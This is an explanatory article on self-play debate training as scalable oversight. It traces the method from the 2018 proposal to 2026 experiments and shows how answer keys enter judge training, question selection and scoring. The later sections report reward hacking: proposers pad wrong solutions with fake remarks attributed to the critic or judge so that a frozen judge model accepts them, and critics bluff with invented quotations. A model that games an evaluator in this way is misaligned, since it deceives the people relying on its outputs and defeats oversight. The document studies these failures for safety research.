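# Answer keys used only for evaluation, not reward, in self-play debate training

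## How debate training works and where the answer key sits

Debate training trains a language model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that outputs like the high-reward ones become more likely. In debate training, two copies of the model argue over an answer, and a judge, which may be a person or another language model, reads the argument and gives a verdict, which determines the reward.

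Researchers in AI safety study debate training as a form of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided. Debate is not needed when a program can check the work, as it can with numerical problems, formal proofs, and code that comes with tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits much of the recent progress in AI to such tasks. A set of mathematics problems usually has an answer key, the reference answers (also called ground-truth labels) that a program uses to score correctness, and a developer can reward the model for matching it. Summaries of long documents, research plans, and choices between competing values have no answer key. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that developers rely for such work on human experts, who are slow and expensive, or on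 ratings from other models, which are brittle and open to exploitation.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training by debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began by sorting tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to do, but the person can still recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In still harder tasks, the person cannot even recognise success, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but it might be mistaken too, so somebody should look for flaws in its objection, then for flaws in the reply to that objection, and so on, which produces a debate.

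Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The rules don't include an answer key. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Training uses self-play, so one model plays both sides and learns from both. Sharing the weights also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent would fail to expose.

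"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to decide, without surveying everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

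Debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make a false statement to an opponent who gains by exposing it. If the opponent can usually expose the lie, and the judge usually recognises the exposure, then lying loses on average and training should push both copies towards honesty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the assumption more simply, that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying, and asks whether this holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

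An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, suggests why debate might help a judge settle harder questions. Let H be a fast algorithm that stands in for the judge and returns yes or no. If one model offers an answer x to a question q, the system can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an x the judge accepts. These questions make up the class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an x the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

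Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^30, or about a billion. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one half has a false count, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After thirty halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob has picked a half with a false count each time, this check shows that Alice's claim is false.

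The argument assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake on the last small step. Irving and colleagues say that it is an analogy, and that whether its central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also list several concerns. Human judges may stick to what they already believed, and agents that have become honest may forget how to expose lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again. Training a system to be as convincing as possible also sounds like training it to deceive. They describe AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by self-play, as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Unlike those rules, a human judge can be persuaded to pick the wrong winner.

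### One training step

Human judges are too slow to decide every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues already suggested training models to predict human verdicts, and recent experiments use an ordinary language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as judge. Training never updated the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's ratings.

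In their game, one copy of the model (the proposer) offers a solution, and the other (the critic) argues against it.

The training program draws a competition-style mathematics question from a dataset that also holds a reference answer, which neither the debaters nor the judge receives. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a visible solution ending in a marked final answer. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. The critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty for going over.

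Next the judge reads the question, the solution and the critique. Its instructions are to decide only whether the proposer's final answer is correct, to ignore persuasive language, and to expect the critic to look for flaws even in a correct solution. The program samples the judge eight times, and the votes can differ because each sample is a fresh run of the model. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic receives 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Eight votes give a smoother signal than a single vote, which could only produce a reward of 0 or 1. The two rewards always add up to 1. This is equivalent to the zero-sum game of 2018, because subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes them sum to zero (here, +0.25 and −0.25).

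Kenton and colleagues then update the weights by training on one randomly chosen turn at a time. If they pick the proposer's turn, the model writes several solutions to the same question, and each gets its own critique and its own eight votes. If they pick the critic's turn, the model writes several critiques of one fixed solution. About half of each batch therefore trains the model to propose and half trains it to criticise, and both halves update the same weights. Their algorithm is proprietary, but common algorithms of this family compare each reward with the average for its group. If the solutions to our question averaged 0.50, the one with a reward of 0.75 is 0.25 above average, and the update makes solutions like it more likely.

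The program that keeps the statistics then compares the proposer's final answer with the answer key. The answer is wrong, although six of the eight votes endorsed it. The program logs it as incorrect, but the learning algorithm never reads that log. The update still goes ahead, and the model becomes slightly more inclined to write solutions like this one.

A single error of this kind does little harm if correct solutions collect more votes than incorrect ones over thousands of questions. The danger is a regular error that the model can find and repeat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as a promising training method and preventing such exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

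In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so users never see the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. In the 2018 version of debate, each agent could choose what to argue for, so neither had to defend a falsehood. Here, when the proposer is right, the critic can earn a high reward only by persuading the judge of something untrue. Whether that is acceptable depends on how it affects the proposer.

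### The comparison runs

To find out what debate contributes, researchers train or test the same models without it. The judge-only baseline has no critic, so no model is rewarded for pointing out mistakes. The proposer writes a solution, the judge reads it without a critique, and the reward is the share of favourable votes.

Consultancy is a related setup in which a single model or person argues for an answer, often an assigned one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in experiments on reading comprehension. Judges who had not read the story spoke with one expert who had, and the expert argued for one of two answers, with an even chance that it was the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful without being truthful. According to *Human-LLM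 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several experiments have found judges less accurate in this kind of consultancy than in debate. Some of that gap may come from forcing the consultant to defend errors half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the solution it reached itself, so that the comparison with debate isolates the critic's contribution.

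Answer-key reward uses no judge. A program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, so the wrong answer in our example would have received 0. The papers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It serves as an approximate ceiling on how well the same model could do if it were never rewarded for a convincing but wrong answer.

### Two kinds of accuracy

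Results from these runs use two accuracy measures that are easy to confuse. Proposer accuracy is the share of proposed answers that match the key. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that agree with the key, either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one.

Suppose the proposer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge accepts 60 of those 70 and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers. Proposer accuracy is 70% and judge accuracy is 80%. If the critic then becomes so forceful that the judge rejects everything, judge accuracy falls to 30%, because only the rejections of the 30 wrong answers are correct. Proposer accuracy on the same answers remains 70%.

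Whether to measure judge accuracy or proposer accuracy depends on the purpose. Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether debate helps a person find the truth, and they assigned the sides in advance, so judge accuracy was the natural measure. It was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. In training, the resulting model is what matters, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a source of rewards, treats proposer accuracy as the final metric. The group adds that proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy does not, as long as the verdicts remain informative on average. Researchers need the answer key to compute either measure.

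### Why the test questions have known answers

Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, but the experiments use questions that have one. Kenton and colleagues leave the key out of the reward to imitate the situation where it is missing, because "if such labels existed, one would simply use them directly". They choose mathematics because the key lets them check whether the imitation worked.

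The reasoning goes back to sandwiching, an experimental design that Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and stop when they are satisfied. The experts then judge whether that satisfaction was justified. If it was not, the researchers revise the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues allow an existing set of answers to replace the experts. Debate experiments on mathematics have a similar design, with a weaker model in place of the ordinary people and the answer key in place of the experts.

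Bowman and colleagues want methods that work "on the first attempt" on tasks where no expert verdict is available to correct them. Tests with an answer key are practice for those tasks. Arcadia Alignment also recommends starting with checkable tasks because a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on the rest. But success on mathematics does not show that a judge could tell sound reasoning from a plausible imitation on a question of taste or policy. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised this objection to earlier debate studies in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, noting that their test questions had clearly right or wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

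In a run like the one above, the answer to every question is stored on disk with the question, but the reward is computed without it. Is such training already label-free, and what role does the answer key still play?

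## Experiments where the answer key shapes the judge or the question

An experiment can depend on the answer key even when the key is left out of the reward. In the main debate experiments from 2018 to 2024, the judge's verdict alone determined whether debaters won or lost, but the researchers had already used the key to train the judge, to choose the two answers under dispute, or both. Running the same experiments on questions without known answers would require a replacement for the key in each of these uses.

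### Judging a picture from a few pixels

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge cannot. One names the true digit and the other has to name a false one. They take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins. Neither debater can lie about a pixel, but the liar can pick pixels that fit the false digit.

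The OpenAI researchers trained the judge, a small image classifier, before any debate took place and then froze it. They trained it on digits with only a few random pixels visible, labeled with the right answer, until it could name the digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four, so taking the winner's digit as the answer would have been correct at the same rates.

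The gain is smaller on a like-for-like comparison. The 59.4% comes from choosing among ten digits, whereas in the game the judge only compares the two digits the debaters named. To compensate, the researchers let the liar try all nine false digits in separate games and win overall if any one lie succeeded. They also ran a version in which the liar names no digit in advance and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten is wrong. The honest debater won 74.4% of those games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Requiring the liar to commit in advance helps the honest debater, because the liar cannot switch to another digit as the pixels appear.

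In this experiment, a search program rather than a trained model chose each pixel, after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, so the result concerns well-played debate and not debate training. The researchers used the correct labels to train the judge and to determine which debater was the honest one, but the rule for winning did not use them. They advised against training the judge during the games because that "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", and debate is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

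### The same game with stronger and weaker players

In August 2026 other researchers ran an improved version of the game, both with judges frozen beforehand and with judges trained during play. They used pictures of digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, each divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of the cells. They also made a harder copy of each collection with a transformation that removes the simple statistical differences between classes. The transformation depends on each picture's true class, so the answer key also shaped the pictures in the harder collections.

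The proposer names a class and then reveals cells that support it, taking turns with an opponent who tries to lower the judge's score for that class. The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. The repeat added a form of consultancy, in which the proposer picks all four cells alone. In both debate and consultancy, the proposer names the class that will score highest with the judge, whether or not it is correct.

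The researchers varied the players' strength with quantilization. A quantilizer ranks its moves and picks at random among the top k, whereas an ordinary search program plays the best move it can find. With k = 1 it plays perfectly, and with k equal to the number of moves it plays at random. Lowering k shows how accurate the verdicts remain as the players get better at exploiting the judge.

In all six collections, consultancy became less accurate as the proposer became stronger against the frozen judges, which had seen only random cells in training. Between random and perfect play, proposer accuracy in consultancy fell by 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits and by 22.8 points on the harder ones. With debate it changed little, ranging from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. On the harder digits, a perfect consultant named the right class 72.0% of the time and a perfect debater 93.0%.

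Most of debate's improvement over the lone judge was available from averaging, without an opponent. When both players pick cells at random, the proposer names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. This average was right for 93.5% of ordinary digits, compared with 60.6% for the judge's guess from a single random set and 95.3% for perfect debate. When the players were equally strong, debate never beat the average by more than 2.9 points in any collection. The researchers suggest that the opponent mainly kept the proposer away from rare combinations of cells that fool the judge.

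They then trained judges during play, using the answer key after each game to correct the judge towards the true class. With these judges, debate no longer had an advantage. When the judge could see which class the proposer had named, consultancy was right for 94.4% of ordinary digits and the best version of debate for 94.1%. On the harder clothing pictures, consultancy was right for 75.5% and the best version of debate for 76.2%.

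These judges had mostly learned to believe the proposer, and their accuracy matched the proposer's almost exactly. Believing the proposer works here because the judge is corrected against the answer key. If a judge trusts a false claim that the visible cells could have exposed, the next correction makes it less trusting of such claims, so the proposer does better by naming the true class. Without those corrections, the proposer could name any class to a judge that believed everything.

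A judge trained with the answer key can still be useless as a source of reward. The researchers trained some judges only to say whether the proposer's claim was correct, not to name the class. The judges' training error fell steadily, but for ten of the thirteen judges, proposer accuracy ended at about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A likely explanation is that when claims are random, a judge can be right nine times in ten by rejecting every claim, which gives the proposer no incentive to make true claims.

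The argument for training the judge anyway is that debate theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, whereas a frozen judge also has blind spots. Debate may then look good merely because the opponent compensates for them. But the researchers accept that their setup is not a realistic protocol, since real judging ultimately depends on human judgement, which developers can train only to a limited extent.

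### A judge trained on the correct answers

An early attempt to train language models to debate also used the answer key to train the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported an experiment with versions of Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Radhakrishnan kept two of the four options for each question, the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the text, but the judge could not. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing its opponent's, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the text.

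The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible outputs before it turns them into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the debater for A received 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the debater for B received −1.5. Nothing in this calculation refers to which answer is right. (Radhakrishnan also added a score from a preference model, which rates text on its own, but found that the debaters learned about as well without it.)

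However, on a share of the questions, the program used the key to train the judge to output the correct choice after reading both arguments. The debaters' next rewards came from the updated judge, so information from the key reached them indirectly.

Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others. The judge picked the right answer 73.1% of the time at the start, 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, scored 67.2%, 66.0% and 67.0% at the same points. Training could only teach the blind judge to memorise answers, which did not help with new questions. The judge that read the arguments evidently got better at evaluating them.

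This gain of 4.6 points came from training the judge, and so from the answer key, rather than from self-play. The three figures describe three stages of the judge, each averaged over the same pool of debaters. Radhakrishnan also sorted the results by the debaters' Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses. Debaters from later in training won more debates, but judge accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters got stronger. Radhakrishnan thought the limited ability of current models was a more likely reason than a flaw in debate.

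Training a judge on the answer key makes sense if the judge's skill carries over to other questions. Radhakrishnan planned to train a judge and debaters on tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and continue training only the debaters on a new task. If the judge still gave reliable verdicts, debate would have worked without using the new task's key for training, though researchers would still need that key to check the result. Radhakrishnan left this test as a next step because it needed more tasks than the team had.

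### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained their judge on human verdicts instead of the answer key. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on transcripts of 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had judged in two earlier studies, one by Michael and colleagues and one by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge learned to reproduce the human verdict and confidence, whether or not the verdict was right. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the verdicts may have been wrong.

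They tuned the judge because the original model was overconfident and too agreeable. It sided with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time. After tuning, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They too debated QuALITY questions, each about a short story that the judge could not read. One side defended the correct answer, and the other defended the "best distractor", the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as most tempting. Both sides gave an opening speech at the same time, then each gave a second speech after reading its opponent's first.

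After some training on existing transcripts, the debaters improved through self-play with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more likely. Arnesen and colleagues produced the pairs with what they call branching rollouts. When the side defending answer A is being trained, its debater writes two different opening speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate. In each version, the debater for A writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives four complete transcripts. The judge reads all four and reports how confident it is in A.

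Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that share the first opening speech, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that share the other. Each second speech gets the confidence from its own transcript as its reward. Each opening speech gets the average of its two transcripts, 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the other. This gives three pairs to learn from, one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of second speeches.

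Arnesen and colleagues trained on the size of the difference between the two rewards, whereas ordinary DPO would record only that the first opening speech was better. They set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other, σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, γ is a constant (7 for debate) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. For the opening speeches, whose rewards differ by 0.3, the target is σ(7 × 0.3), or about 0.89. For the second speeches, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, it is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 0.80. Training then moves the model's preference towards the target. The team also tried other ways of turning confidence into a reward, but used the confidence itself because the resulting debaters won slightly more often.

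Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, and the program collects pairs for both answers to every question. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. Half of the pairs defended the wrong answer, and no step in the calculation depended on which answer was correct.

The fully trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, compared with 31% for the version that had learned only from existing transcripts. On 433 questions kept out of training, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of verdicts in their favour from 36% to 50%, but judge accuracy stayed flat.

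By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' trend was noisy. Nearly everything the consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The debaters' new skills also transferred better to another judge, untuned GPT-4o. The correlation between a version's win rate with the tuned judge and its win rate with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

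To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge the consultants' speeches in three different ways:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

These figures are averages over all versions of the debaters and consultants. Most of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate closes once the judge can compare a case for each answer. Only the remaining two points could reflect training against an opponent and being able to reply. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates. Refutation, the mechanism the 2018 proposal relied on, therefore seems to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues think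 the remaining gap may come from training, because an empty or repetitive speech looks worse next to a better one and so gets less reward.

### Did the 2024 gains need a key?

Arnesen and colleagues write that their gains in judge accuracy came "without the requirement of a ground truth supervision signal". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* says more briefly that self-play training improves judge accuracy. Whether Arnesen and colleagues' claim is correct depends on how much of the experiment it covers.

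It is true of the debaters. Their reward was a fixed judge's confidence, and the team compared reward formulas by win rate, which requires no key. The 4-point gain comes from comparing earlier and later debaters with the same judge and questions, so only the debaters' skill changed. This is much better evidence for self-play than the 4.6 points in Radhakrishnan's experiment, where the judge was learning from the key.

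The judge learned from human verdicts, but the answer key had helped to train those humans. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the human judges saw the correct answer after every debate and competed on a leaderboard. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue the debate. A perfect score would be 0, and a judge who finished at 80% after continuing twice would score log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. Michael and colleagues wanted their judges to learn from mistakes as quickly as possible, and they noted that such feedback may be missing when AI systems debate each other.

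Khan and colleagues tried to keep this influence small. Their 30 recruits answered 24 practice questions and saw the correct answer after each one, but those questions came from an easy set about magazine articles, while the experiment used hard questions about science fiction stories. The team then kept 21 recruits based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They compared this selection with the key only afterwards, and found that accuracy gave a similar ranking. A developer could use most of this procedure for questions without known answers if some easier questions with known answers were available for practice.

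The questions depended more heavily on the key. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time chose the correct answer and agreed that the question was unambiguous, while fewer than half of those with 45 seconds chose correctly. Of the three wrong options, they kept only the best distractor. Arnesen and colleagues also used only the hard subset of QuALITY, and they paired answers this way for both training and testing. Exactly one side was therefore right in every debate, and the judge could not err by overlooking a third answer.

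A good distractor also gives the dishonest side something to argue. Khan and colleagues found that on other question sets, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Such concessions raise judge accuracy without showing that debate works. If a debater always concedes when it is wrong, the judge gets a perfect score, but only because somebody assigned that debater the wrong answer. On an open question, both candidate answers might be wrong, or the wrong one might be too weak for anyone to learn from the debate.

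In the 2024 result, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from seeing a case for each answer. That comparison is most useful when one of the two answers is certain to be correct, which only the answer key could guarantee. Arnesen and colleagues showed the 4-point gain from self-play only for pairs of answers prepared using the key. In later experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer writes its own solution, so the debate can begin without anyone knowing the right answer.

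## Experiments where the answer key is used only for scoring

In 2026, three research groups ran debates in which the proposer wrote its own solution and the judge had never trained on the answer key. They used the key only to score the results, so they could check whether a model that did better with the judge also got more questions right. All three found settings where adding a critic made the proposer more accurate. They reached different conclusions about what happens to the judge and whether the critic has to learn.

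### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of questions similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They split the questions randomly in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. When solving the problems itself, the judge got 66.7% of the test half right. The model being trained started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of a model to train the next.

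In the judge-only baseline, the reward rose throughout training, but proposer accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less often. This is reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task.

In one solution from the second half of a baseline run, the proposer had to count the possible typing orders for a secretary's afternoon. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible piles, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the older letters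 remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order, or be missing because it was already typed, so each pile allows k + 2 orders. Adding these up over all 128 piles gives 704. The proposer filled the rest of its solution with claims that its logic was sound, some of them written as if they came from the critic or the judge. The judge retraced the steps, repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted 128.

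Imitated remarks of this kind appeared in about 90% of the proposer's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so its evaluations shrank only because the solutions had changed.

With a critic, the reward rose less, and the verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer. Proposer accuracy climbed until about 40% of the way through training, then levelled off instead of falling. It peaked later than in the baseline, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to propose and partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

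The peak accuracies on held-out questions were:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Every method raised the model's accuracy well above the judge's 66.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, debate would get about 21 more right than the baseline at its best, and answer-key reward would get about 26 more right than debate.

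Kenton and colleagues express the benefit as the share of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This is their 45% figure, which is sensitive to small errors in any of the three accuracies because it divides one small difference by another. The share would be 23% if the true peak for debate were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if the ceiling were at the lower end of its own interval. The ceiling also comes from a single run.

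The researchers report a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy is higher than the baseline's. They pooled the answers from all runs of each method, worked out how likely each possible accuracy was given the number of right answers, and drew 100,000 pairs of accuracies at random. The probability is the share of draws in which debate's accuracy was higher. They warn that this figure is overconfident because it counts several attempts at the same question as independent evidence, although attempts at a hard question tend to all fail. Based on the published intervals, the 2.11-point difference is about three standard errors. If the repeated attempts provided only as much evidence as a quarter as many independent ones, the standard errors would double and the probability would drop to about 93%.

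Pooling also ignores differences between training runs. The three baseline runs differed only in their random starting point, whereas the four debate runs differed in the critic's word limit or its instructions. Kenton and colleagues found that the debate runs varied about as much as the baseline runs, which is reassuring, but it is still a comparison of four runs with three. They give more weight to the shape of the curves than to the two-point difference, and the curves do differ more clearly. The baseline lost accuracy after its peak and debate did not. (Each peak comes from the best step of a run, which the researchers found with the answer key.)

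### How the critic changed the proposer

After training against a critic, the proposer no longer wrote the imitated remarks, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the peak is higher because the judge stays accurate, which lets the model keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion yields more reward. They say they cannot explain in detail why the judge stays accurate or why debate levels off below the ceiling.

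Some critiques identified real errors, as debate theory expects. In one debate from 65% of the way through training, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a condition that every valid case must satisfy, then wrongly assumed that a valid case could reach the boundary of that condition. In fewer than 100 words, the critic correctly objected that at the boundary the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem needs three. The judge ruled against the proposer.

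The critic also learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of a question, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes, but seldom a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded when it found nothing wrong, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution, because the critic's reward depended only on votes against the proposer.

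Kenton and colleagues tested when the players stopped improving by having proposers play critics saved slightly earlier or later in the same run. If a later proposer wins more often against the same critic, the proposer is still learning. By this test, the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. The test uses only win rates, so a developer could run it on questions without known answers. It can show that learning has stopped, but not whether the players had become more accurate or only better at winning.

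The scoring rule also made the judge's work harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. A judge that accepts the critic's objection to a step therefore still has to work out the answer before it can vote. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which comes from letting the judge settle one small point instead of solving the whole problem. Similarly, the answer key gives full credit to a correct answer with bad reasoning, so proposer accuracy measures how often the model's answer is right, not whether its argument is sound.

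### Weaker judges, fewer questions and hostile instructions

If the critic helps by doing some of the judge's reasoning, it should help most when the judge can do little reasoning of its own. Kenton and colleagues tested this by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem unaided. They also added a version of debate with a third turn, in which the proposer answers the critique before the judge votes.

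With the weakened judge, the judge-only baseline went wrong sooner. Debate with a critique kept the verdicts closer to the key than the baseline did, and adding a rebuttal kept them closer still. Proposer accuracy was also lowest for the baseline and highest with the rebuttal. With a critique and a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a model almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge had trained with a critique alone. Early experiments with the ordinary judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal, apparently because its verdicts were already staying accurate without one.

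The weakened judge's verdicts were less accurate than the ordinary judge's throughout, but with the rebuttal their accuracy fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting accuracy, although a lower starting accuracy does slow learning. In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations, and the proposer replied with more forceful language in its rebuttals. The proposer still became more accurate, but neither player argued in the way the researchers had hoped.

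Results for one judge may not carry over to another, even among capable models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop slightly too small to be statistically significant. The debaters argued for assigned answers and were not trained, so the experiment measures only how a judge responds to a given debate. Kenton and colleagues used a single model as judge, at two strengths, and have not tested whether another model would perform as well.

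Reducing the number of training questions also made the model exploit the judge sooner. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the runs with 20% of the training questions, the model trained with answer-key reward overfit, doing better on those questions and worse on new ones. Under the judge's reward, success carried over to new questions much more easily. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skill is partly specific to the question, whereas a weakness in the judge may be the same for every question.

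Developers often test a trained model on questions it has never seen and treat a large gap between training and held-out reward as a warning. In these runs, that check was less useful with the judge's reward than with answer-key reward. The gap was smaller because whatever persuaded the judge in training also persuaded it on new questions. In the baseline, held-out reward kept rising while held-out accuracy fell, and only scoring against the answer key revealed the difference.

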